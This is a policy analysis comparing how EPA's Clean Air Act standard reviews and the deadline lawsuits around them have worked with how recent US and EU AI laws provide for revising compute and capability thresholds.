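The new process probably explains only part of the improvement. Particulate matter reviews got shorter, from nine years to about five and a half for the one that ended in 2013. The length of ozone reviews hardly changed, and those that ended in 2008 and 2015 each took more than seven years. The larger change is that EPA started each review sooner after the last one. It began the next particulate matter review right after the 2006 decision, and the next ozone review within about half a year of the 2008 decision. Environmental groups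 had also become quicker to sue, and the effect of that can't be separated from the effect of the 2006 changes.

The 2006 changes to the review process were meant to save time, but those of 2007 and 2009 added steps. Each added step was defensible by itself, but together they made it hard to finish a review in five years without cutting outside scrutiny, as EPA did for ozone in 2020.

### The bills for a ten-year cycle

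Another response is to change the deadline. House Republicans proposed ten-year reviews in similar bills in 2017 and 2024, but neither became law. In June 2025, Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia introduced the latest version, the *Clean Air and Economic Advancement Reform Act* (2025), or CLEAR Act. Reilly (2025) reported in *House GOP introducing bills to overhaul Clean Air Act* that it was partly a response to the 2024 fine particle limit. Ripon Advance reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 27 to 23 on January 21, 2026, as one of seven Clean Air Act bills the committee passed along party lines. In July, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed that vote as the bill's latest step.

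The bill changes "five-year intervals" in section 109(d) to "10-year intervals" for both EPA's and CASAC's reviews. It keeps the starting date of December 31, 1980, so on the fixed calendar the deadlines would fall in 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 and 2030. EPA reviewed all six pollutants between 2011 and 2020, so it would be up to date as soon as the bill passed. If the ten years instead ran from the last completed review, only carbon monoxide and lead would be overdue, and lead only since October 2026.

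Supporters mostly point to the burden on states and industry. Carter said that "overly strict, outdated" standards had held back states' economic growth. In *House Committee Advances Most Comprehensive CAA Revisions in 35 Years*, the National Association of Manufacturers said the standards were making it harder for companies to get permits and that the bill would make the process "more workable for manufacturers." The argument about states has some force. States' clean-up plans for the 1997 fine particle limits were not due until April 2008, and by then EPA had tightened one of the limits.

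Another argument for a ten-year interval doesn't depend on the costs. An agency that needs six or seven years for a careful review will always break a five-year deadline, and judges then set its schedule. If Congress had required reviews every ten years from the start, EPA, working at the same pace, would have been on time for ten of the 17 reviews that followed an earlier one. It would have missed the deadline for an eleventh, the 1997 particulate matter review, by 17 days.

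Opponents say that EPA would not have worked at the same pace. In 2017, 14 health organizations, including the American Lung Association, objected that the public deserves protection based on current science, "certainly not a schedule that is twice as long." Walke predicted that EPA would miss the new deadline too, and the eight-year reviews support his prediction. The effect of a longer interval depends on whether more of the delay comes from the work itself or from Administrators' reluctance to start. A longer interval gives EPA more time to do the work, but it also gives an Administrator who doesn't want to start a review five more years before anyone can object.

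A ten-year review cycle would do some harm even if EPA met every deadline. In 2006, Administrator Johnson kept the annual fine particle limit at 15 µg/m³ against CASAC's advice. Under a ten-year cycle, EPA would not have had to review that limit again until October 2016, almost four years after it actually cut the limit to 12.

EPA could still revise a standard early, because the bill doesn't change the sentence in section 109(d)(1) that allows it. Supporters can fairly say that urgent science need not wait ten years. But early revisions are optional, the White House stopped one in 2011, and petitioners are asking the Supreme Court to require a thorough review first. If they won, every early revision would need the full review process, which nobody could compel EPA to begin for ten years.

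The bill covered more than the review interval, so the committee vote doesn't cleanly show opinion on the interval. The bill would also let the Administrator consider whether areas are likely to attain a health standard when choosing among levels that protect health, and would give state officials three of CASAC's seven seats. Walke spent most of his testimony on how the bill treats cost and attainability, and less on timing. Cress, in *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*, an analysis from the law firm Baker Botts, pointed to the narrow margins in Congress.

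## What the deadline suits achieved and what they cost

At least 13 of the 22 health reviews that EPA has completed since 1980 followed a deadline suit. The suits got EPA to finish reviews it had neglected for years, and EPA changed the standard more often after a suit than without one. But the groups that sue choose which reviews to target, and business groups complain that this gives those groups control of EPA's agenda.

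### Reviews with and without a suit

EPA finished six other health reviews without any known deadline suit. The table omits the remaining three (nitrogen dioxide in 1985 and 1996, particulate matter in 1987) because it is unclear what led EPA to finish them.

| | After a deadline suit | No known suit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 13 | 6 |
| Median years late | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Changed the health standard | 8 | 1 |
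| Known D.C. Circuit rulings on the health limits | 9 | 1 |
| Rulings that upheld the limits in full | 6 | 0 |

The large gap between eight of 13 and one of six comes from only 19 reviews. If the nine changes had fallen at random among them, the six reviews without a suit would have had at most one change about 9 percent of the time. Adding the three unclear reviews to either group narrows the gap slightly.

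A bigger problem is that the suits are not random. A group can sue only after EPA has missed a deadline, so the reviews that led to suits are bound to be late. Groups also have more reason to sue when they expect a tighter limit, and the new evidence that prompts a lawsuit would push EPA toward a change anyway. The comparison therefore can't show that suits cause either changes or delays.

Comparing reviews finished under the same president helps a little, and it removes most of the difference between reviews that followed a suit and those that didn't. Under Clinton, EPA changed the standard in one of three reviews that followed a suit and one of two that didn't. In Trump's first term, it kept the standard in all four reviews, two of which followed suits. The gap comes from the George W. Bush and Obama years, when EPA changed the standard in seven of eight reviews that followed a suit. The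 only review without a suit in those years ended in 2016, when EPA kept the lead standard. The Administrator and the evidence probably affected the outcomes more than the suits did.

Reviews that followed suits have held up fairly well in the D.C. Circuit. Of the nine rulings on their health limits, six upheld the limits in full, one was mixed, and two went against EPA. Both losses concerned decisions to leave a limit unchanged, for sulfur dioxide in 1996 and for annual fine particles in 2006. In both cases the judges objected to the Administrator's reasons, not to hurried science. The only ruling on a review that did not follow a suit came in 1999, when the court told EPA to reconsider part of its 1997 ozone decision, so there is almost no basis for comparing the two groups.

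The welfare standards did worse. The court sent back those from the 2006, 2008 and 2015 reviews, all of which followed deadline suits. EPA was refused six extra weeks in the 2015 review, but that time would probably not have fixed a problem it had failed to solve since the 1980s.

### How long a suit takes to produce a decision

The wait depends mostly on how much work EPA has done before anyone sues.

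| Review | Suit filed | State of the review | Decision published | Years from suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | October 1991 | Science finished | March 1993 | 1.4 |
| Particulate matter | March 2003 | Criteria in draft | October 2006 | 3.6 |
| Ozone | March 2003 | Under way | March 2008 | 5.0 |
| Lead | May 2004 | Not started | November 2008 | 4.5 |
| Sulfur dioxide | September 2005 | Not started | June 2010 | 4.8 |
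| Particulate matter | February 2012 | Science finished | January 2013 | 0.9 |

Counted from the filing of the suit, the median is about three and a half years for the 13 sued reviews, leaving out carbon monoxide, whose filing date is unclear. Unsued reviews have no filing date, but they can be compared with sued reviews by counting from the start of the work. By that measure, the lead and sulfur dioxide reviews in the table took about four years each, within the range of the unsued ozone reviews of 1997 and 2020.

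The best evidence that suits got EPA to act comes from the years around 2003. An EPA official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the agency did not review the standards on a regular cycle before 2003 (*Environmental Litigation*, 2014). Starting that year, groups filed four deadline suits that together covered all six pollutants. EPA settled two and worked under court orders in the other two. By April 2012 it had finished seven reviews, five of which changed a standard.

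EPA had begun the ozone and particulate matter reviews before the first of these suits, so it would probably have finished them eventually. Nothing suggests that it was about to begin reviews of lead or sulfur dioxide.

### The "sue and settle" complaint

Critics of the suits mostly accept that they make EPA act. They object to who decides what it acts on.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this case in a May 2013 report, *Sue and Settle: Regulating Behind Closed Doors*. In its account, an advocacy group sues an agency over a missed duty, the agency chooses not to defend itself, and the two sides privately agree on a settlement that commits the agency to act. Kovacs (2017), in *Examining “Sue and Settle” Agreements*, summarized the findings for Congress on the Chamber's behalf. The 2013 report counted 71 such cases against EPA and other agencies from 2009 to 2012, which led to more than 100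 regulatory actions. It found 60 Clean Air Act settlements in those four years, compared with 27, 38 and 28 in the three previous presidential terms. The Chamber's *Sue and Settle Updated* (2017) added another 77 from Obama's second term.

Some of the evidence does suggest a friendly relationship between EPA and the groups that sue it. In one 2010 case that Kovacs cites, EPA and the plaintiffs filed their consent decree on the same day as the lawsuit. Yeatman's *Deadline Citizen Suits* describes officials who moved between EPA and these groups. Alfredo Armendariz advised the environmental group WildEarth Guardians before heading EPA's regional office in Dallas. He carried out measures there that resulted from one of the group's suits, and he later joined the Sierra Club.

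Yeatman's main argument doesn't depend on collusion. EPA has missed nearly all its deadlines in the programs he studied, so a group can sue over almost any of them and win, and EPA must then move staff to that rule. Environmental groups were parties to 74 of the 75 settled deadline suits he counted from 1997 to 2013. Congress put deadlines and citizen suits into the 1970 Act partly because it feared industry would capture regulators. Yeatman thinks that together these provisions have let environmental groups capture EPA instead.

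Tyson (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Sue-and-Settle in Environmental Litigation*, agreed with the Chamber that settlements had multiplied but found much less secret rulemaking than it alleged. He divided settlements into two kinds. A "decision-forcing" decree sets a date for a decision but not its outcome, so the public can still comment before EPA decides. A "substantive" decree commits the agency to a particular result. Tyson thought only substantive decrees harmed public participation, and he wanted to abolish them. His example was an industry case, which a paper trade association agreed to drop if EPA adopted specific emission figures.

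The settlements over air quality standards have forced EPA to make decisions. Some of the suits were also adversarial. EPA argued for slower schedules in 1994, 2005, 2012 and 2014, and judges gave it less time than it wanted each time. The two settlements that followed the 2003 and 2005 suits were with George W. Bush's EPA, which seems unlikely to have been an ally of the plaintiffs.

Still, setting a date favors one side. Tyson describes a decree that required EPA to decide whether Eagle River, Alaska, had met the PM10 standard, and he acknowledges that local industry would have preferred no finding. A company that expects a tighter limit likewise gains from every year without a decision, but that gain comes from EPA breaking the law.

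### Pruitt's directive

Scott Pruitt objected to these settlements long before he ran EPA. In 2013, when he was Oklahoma's attorney general, he and 11 other attorneys general sued the agency, claiming that it encouraged lawsuits from particular environmental groups, and a federal judge quickly dismissed the case, High Country News reported. Pruitt said "the days of regulation through litigation are over" when he issued a directive on October 16, 2017, to end the practice (EPA 2017).

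Pruitt (2017) wrote in *Directive Promoting Transparency and Public Participation in Consent Decrees and Settlement Agreements* that others had reported that past settlements "appeared" to result from collusion. The directive told EPA to publish notices of intent to sue and to notify the states and companies a suit might affect. According to Mondaq's *EPA Directive Provides Additional Opportunities for Stakeholder Participation in Consent Decree Negotiations*, EPA also had to try to include them in negotiations and seek their agreement before settling. Publishing the notices was sensible, but seeking companies' agreement to a deadline was more questionable because some of them benefit from delay.

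The directive could not stop anyone from suing or excuse EPA from a deadline it had missed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the new policy in *What is Sue and Settle?* but still listed six notices of intent to sue from late June through August 2018. Administrator Michael Regan appears to have withdrawn the directive in 2022. The suit that environmental groups filed that year over the secondary standards ended in a consent decree.

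### What GAO found

Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked GAO to examine the complaint. GAO looked at all 32 major rules that EPA issued from May 31, 2008 to June 1, 2013. A major rule is generally one that has an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Nine followed settlements of deadline suits, five followed court orders in such suits, and 18 had no connection to a deadline suit. Four of the 14 that followed suits were air quality standards, for lead, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide and particulate matter.

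The nine rules came from seven settlements, all under the Clean Air Act. Each settlement set a schedule but did not dictate what the rules would say. The Act required EPA to publish a draft of each settlement for comment. Six drafts drew between one and 19 comments each. The seventh, which led to the one-hour limits on nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide, drew none.

Kovacs fairly complains that these comments rarely change anything. The Chamber asked for a later date in the 2012 particulate matter settlement, and EPA itself had wanted more time, but the date stayed the same.

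Supporters of the suits have also overstated the study's findings. The Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Debunks Republicans' Sue and Settle Myth* claimed that deadline suits don't often end in settlements. But EPA and Justice Department officials told GAO that they often settle such suits because the government is very unlikely to win.

For a five-year period, GAO set out to cover every major rule that followed a settlement. Kovacs objected that it studied only seven of more than 60 settlements, but the others he counted did not produce major rules in that period. However, the period ended too soon to include some expensive rules, such as the 2015 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which Kovacs traces to a 2010 settlement.

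His other objection is stronger. GAO relied on EPA to identify which rules followed settlements, because no public database links the two. GAO also relied on EPA officials for its conclusion that settlements had a "limited" effect on the agency's priorities, and those officials had an interest in saying they still controlled their own agenda.

The word "limited" also fits poorly with the figure of 14 of 32 major rules. Officials said that the suits changed the timing and order of rules but not which rules EPA issued. But when an agency is years behind, the order largely determines which rules are in force at any given time.

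### Whether court dates displaced more useful work

The clearest evidence that deadline suits displaced other work comes from EPA's reviews of limits on toxic air pollutants. By October 2014, EPA had finished 28 of these reviews, 27 of them after deadline suits, and another 57 were overdue. Officials told GAO that most of the resources for these reviews were going to 27 overdue ones listed in a 2011 settlement. Reviews outside that settlement mostly had to wait, whatever their merits.

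States say they lost out as well. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, quotes EPA telling New Mexico that the agency could not review the state's plan in time to meet the dates in a consent decree. That decree came from the WildEarth Guardians suit that Armendariz later dealt with. Yeatman's account suggests that EPA was partly responsible for the time pressure because it read the decree's deadline as also covering states' plans to reduce haze.

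The best figure on how lawsuits affect spending comes from another agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service. In fiscal 2011, it had $20.9 million for listing endangered species and designating their habitat. According to Kovacs, it spent $15.8 million of that, about three-quarters, on work required by court orders and settlements. Litigation can therefore determine how an agency spends most of a program's budget, but the figure doesn't show whether the agency would have spent the money better on its own.

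EPA's funding makes displacement more plausible. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments added 338 dated requirements, and by fiscal 2012 EPA's budget was 13 percent smaller than in 1990 after inflation, according to Yeatman. EPA budget officials told GAO that they don't move money between offices during a budget cycle because of a settlement. That practice protects EPA's water and waste programs, but not the other work of the air office, which handles most of the rules that deadline suits affect.

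A suit would have led to more deaths overall only if EPA had postponed a rule that protected more people than the one the suit advanced. Neither the Chamber nor Yeatman identifies such a rule. Most of the Chamber's examples are rules it considers too expensive, which is a different objection.

The air quality reviews suggest that the suits did little harm by delaying other reviews. The first of the four suits that began in 2003 covered ozone and particulate matter, which affect the most people, and EPA finished those reviews first. Reviews without a suit did tend to wait. In 2014, EPA was late on both ozone and lead but had a court date only for ozone. It finished the ozone review in October 2015 and the lead review a year later, leaving the lead standard unchanged. In 2016, groups sued over nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide but not carbon monoxide. EPA still hasn't reviewed carbon monoxide,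 though that delay probably matters little.

Kovacs also argues that negotiated deadlines produce hurried, defective rules. His main example is the 2012 limit on mercury from power plants, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2015 because EPA had ignored costs. But EPA had misread the Act, and it could have made that mistake on any schedule.

Both critics trace the problem to Congress. Kovacs wants Congress to extend or stagger the deadlines. Yeatman would accept that, or have judges consider all of EPA's overdue duties when they decide how fast it can finish the one in the suit. Yeatman's test would better account for EPA's workload, but it would also let the agency use each missed deadline as an excuse for the others.

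### What suits cannot do

A court can order EPA only to make a decision, so a suit cannot change a standard that the Administrator decides to keep. A suit also cannot give EPA more staff. EPA negotiated later dates in five of the seven settlements GAO studied. It also had to renegotiate the 2011 settlement on toxic pollutants because it could not finish the reviews on time.

A suit can't produce a review on time, because nobody can sue until the deadline has passed. If EPA hasn't started the review by then, it will probably finish about four years late even if a group sues at the first opportunity.

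A suit usually produces only one decision per pollutant, after which EPA can fall behind again. Groups have sued three times over ozone and three times over particulate matter. EPA officials told GAO in 2014 that, after the suits that began in 2003, they were trying to keep to a five-year cycle. The next few reviews were less late, but the improvement did not last.

The suits also happen only if someone wants a decision enough to pay for a lawyer, and nobody appears to have sued over any of the health reviews now overdue.

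## AI laws that call for thresholds to be revised

The Clean Air Act sets a date for each review, makes any revised standard binding, and lets anyone sue once the date has passed. No AI law in the United States or the European Union appears to combine all three. California sets a yearly deadline, but only for advice to lawmakers. The EU lets regulators change the threshold themselves but sets no deadline for doing so. Neither approach appears to have produced a revised threshold.

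### Two kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law covers an AI model. California, New York and Illinois chose 10^26 operations, and the EU chose 10^25, a tenth as many. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give expert help to someone building a chemical weapon. Developers test whether a model has reached that level, and if it has, they are supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

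Before training a model, a company can work out how much computation it will use, so it knows whether the law applies. But computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, though they come later and can miss things the model can do. The laws therefore tend to use computation to determine which developers must write a safety framework. Capability thresholds in the framework determine what the developer does about a particular model.

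The state laws leave capability thresholds to the companies. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of these laws, a developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million a year must publish a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk," but SB 53 doesn't set those thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers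 folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The EU AI Act comes closer to setting a capability threshold. It puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test is written into the Act and rises as the best models improve. But it compares a model with other models rather than with a level of danger, and in practice models are classified mostly by the 10^25 figure, because the Act presumes that any model above it qualifies. For particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the EU's voluntary code of practice has companies define their own risk tiers.

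### How a fixed number goes out of date

A compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As companies spend more on training, ordinary models pass it, and the law covers developers that lawmakers didn't have in mind. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same performance, so a dangerous model can stay below it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to the state, supported thresholds because they help keep a law narrow, but warned that numerical ones are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete."

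The EU's threshold is an example of the first problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The best-known count of models above it comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave that count as more than 30 in May, but took the figure second-hand and marked its sourcing as weak. Epoch had already listed about that many in mid-2025, so the true number is probably well above 30 by now.

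The American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and fewer models have passed it. In October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful in 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the American threshold will cover about as many models in 2027 as the EU's did in 2025.

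The second problem is harder to see because nobody keeps a list of dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate it falls tenfold in a little over two years, though their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means this could take from about a year and a half to almost four years. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. If the same pace has continued, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

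Carnegie gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Its latest models at the time fell below 10^26, but US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards than similar American models. This is evidence of weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, so it only partly supports the point.

The revenue threshold can also become outdated. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that, when Illinois was considering its bill, opponents said $500 million would mean less as AI companies grew. They also worried about small companies that build on other developers' models. In California, at least, the wording mostly addresses that concern. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so making light changes to someone else's model doesn't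 qualify it as one.

### The 2023 executive order and California's vetoed bill

The 10^26 threshold began as a temporary figure in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These numbers were to apply only until the commerce secretary defined better technical conditions, which the secretary was then to update "as needed on a regular basis." The order gave no date for either step and, like most executive orders, created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

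The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The temporary number outlasted the order because state lawmakers adopted it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill uses the same figure.

California's SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in August 2024, had the strongest revision clause of any AI bill discussed here. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill requiring developers to assess their models' risks, with outside audits, before using or releasing them. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a state agency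 was to issue regulations updating the compute threshold, with the aim of covering models that posed a significant risk of critical harm.

The drafters also provided that if the agency missed the deadline for its first regulation, the original 10^26 definition would stay in force until it issued one. As with a late air quality review, this avoids a gap in the law but puts no pressure on the agency to act.

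Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to compute thresholds in general, and revising the threshold every year would have only partly addressed it. SB 53, which built on the work of a group Newsom appointed after the veto, uses the same compute threshold.

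### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under section 22757.14, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence "on or before January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter," and recommend whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These definitions contain the 10^26 and $500 million figures. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore them.

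An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, without a new law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July 2025. By September lawmakers had replaced that power with the department's report, one of several changes the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* still credits the report with giving the definitions some adaptability, although the report binds nobody. The department must produce it, whereas the attorney general could have chosen not to use the earlier power.

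Lawmakers also changed the purpose of a revision. SB 1047 aimed its threshold at models likely to cause serious harm, while SB 53 calls for the department to keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." As the largest models grow, the natural way to do that is to raise the threshold. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations could then lose coverage because others had overtaken it, even though it had become no safer. EPA cannot loosen a standard on similar grounds, because it must judge whether the standard protects health.

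Three of the five factors the department must weigh favor simple numbers. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be easy to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three, while a capability threshold does badly, especially on the first. The department must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, but Congress has not supplied one.

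The California Department of Technology had started the process by spring 2026. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it invited comments on the three definitions until June 1, offered information sessions, and reserved the right to publish responses under their authors' names. The first report is not due until January 1, 2027.

If the report comes late, SB 53 gives no one a clear remedy. Its penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. California courts can order a public agency to carry out a plain legal duty, so a determined plaintiff could probably get an order for the report. But the report is only advice, and no judge would order the Legislature to act on it.

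### The developers' own yearly reviews

SB 53 also requires each large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This yearly review is the only regular one that the law requires for capability thresholds. Companies write those thresholds themselves, so they can use a review to loosen them as easily as to tighten them, provided they publish their reasons.

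The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for failing to publish or send a required document, making false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or not complying with the company's own framework. Skipping the yearly review isn't on that list. The attorney general could probably still seek a penalty under the framework provision, because the framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it. A company that promised a yearly review in its framework and skipped it would be violating the framework. The case would be harder if the framework was vague about timing.

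There is a reasonable argument for leaving so much to the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Because the companies have much of the expertise, the law has them disclose what they do while the state collects evidence for later rules. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and its thresholds need to be good enough only until the next law. The argument depends on the Legislature returning to the subject, which the yearly report is meant to encourage.

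### The EU's power to change its threshold

The European Commission can change the thresholds without a new law. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission issues under a power the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by three more.

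The word "shall" makes this a duty, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art." The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It sets no deadline for the Commission to check whether a change has become necessary, so the Commission can delay the check without missing a date.

Article 112 sets review dates, but none specifically for the compute threshold. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year, and to report on the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that. The 2029 report could cover the compute threshold, but by then the figure would be about six years old.

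LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The same note put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have led toward a capability test. In April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold was still 10^25 in May. The main argument for caution, which Bertuzzi also identified, is that companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

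In the EU, a threshold that covers too many models does less harm than it otherwise would, because developers can contest their models' classification. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. But each argument takes the developer and the Commission time, and the number of models above the threshold is growing.

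The Commission put a different threshold in guidelines, which are easier to change because it can rewrite them without asking the Parliament or the Council, though they don't bind the courts. The July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be.

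Member states and EU institutions can ask the EU's courts to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, and private parties can do so in narrower circumstances. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a December 13, 2013 deadline to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission finally adopted them in September 2017, almost two years after losing. The law in that case set a date, whereas a government suing over the AI threshold would first have to show that a change had become necessary, a judgment the Act leaves largely to the Commission.

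### New York and Illinois

New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final version adopted some of California's key definitions. It also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes this as authority to adopt rules that implement the act "as needed."

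The office has no deadline for using that power, which may not extend to the threshold, because an agency that implements a law normally can't change a number the legislature wrote into it. The office could still, for example, issue binding rules on how developers count their operations, which California's Department of Technology cannot do. Such rules would affect how many models fall under the law.

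Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's and uses the same thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce it, and private citizens can't sue under it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a separate bill, would have required a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates, much as in California. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, a week before SB 315 passed the legislature. SB 315 has no known requirement that the state do such a review, so its two thresholds will probably stay the same until lawmakers amend them.

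According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 requires developers to update their frameworks every year and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028. California dropped a similar audit requirement, which would have begun in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. An auditor reading the framework each year would probably notice if the company had failed to update it, so Illinois has a check on capability thresholds that California lacks, although the auditor can't tell the company where to set them.

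### Who must act, and who can enforce a missed date

The table lists the duties and powers in each law, with the two that did not survive at the end.

| Law | Who acts | By when | Does the result bind? | Who can enforce a missed date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, definitions | Department of Technology | January 1, 2027, then yearly | No, the Legislature must amend the law | Nobody named | First report not yet due |
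| California SB 53, company frameworks | Large developers | At least yearly | Yes, on the company that writes it | Attorney general, indirectly | First reviews falling due around January |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | "When necessary" | Yes, unless Parliament or Council objects | No date to enforce | No known revision |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | August 2029 for the general report | No | Member states and EU institutions | Not yet due |
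| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | "As needed" | Yes, within its powers | No date to enforce | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Yearly | Yes, on the company that writes it | Attorney general and emergency agency | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | January 1, 2027, then yearly | Yes | Nobody named, old number stays | Vetoed in 2024 |
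| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce secretary | "Regular basis" | Yes | Nobody | Revoked in 2025, rule never finished |

The Commerce Department was the only regulator with a clear chance to revise an AI threshold before 2026. It had 15 months and did not complete a rule, but it had no deadline. The other laws are too new to have a record, except the EU's, whose duty to revise has applied since August 2025 but has no fixed date.

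Congress has not passed a comparable law, and no federal bill with a duty to revise thresholds appears to have come close to passing in 2026, so the states may change their rules first. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts on November 18. The panel proposed that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for AI safety, and that independent testing take place throughout development. If lawmakers agreed, state officials could write the first measurable capability thresholds into American law, and would then have to keep them current.

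California legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Department of Technology's first report is due less than four weeks later, so it should arrive while they are drafting bills. Any bill they pass will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

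## What the air quality record suggests for AI threshold laws

The air quality standards are probably the best-developed American example of rules that an agency must keep up to date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 federal efforts to revisit old rules. Only five combined a prior commitment to re-examine a policy with a real effort to gather new evidence, and the air standards were the most fully developed of the five. Six of the other efforts had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. By comparison, EPA's late reviews look like a partial success. How much AI lawmakers can learn from them depends on how closely an AI threshold resembles an air standard.

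### How far the comparison holds

An air standard limits the pollution people breathe, so a standard that is too weak harms them directly. A compute threshold mostly decides which companies must meet other requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so an outdated one does harm indirectly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a tool for matching duties to companies, and as a compromise between what a law ought to regulate and what officials can measure. Capability thresholds are closer to air standards because they mark a level of danger, but in American law the companies write them.

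The evidence for reviewing an AI threshold is also harder to get. EPA can draw on published studies and a national network of air monitors. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models and usually know first what a new model can do, so a regulator may depend on data from the companies it regulates.

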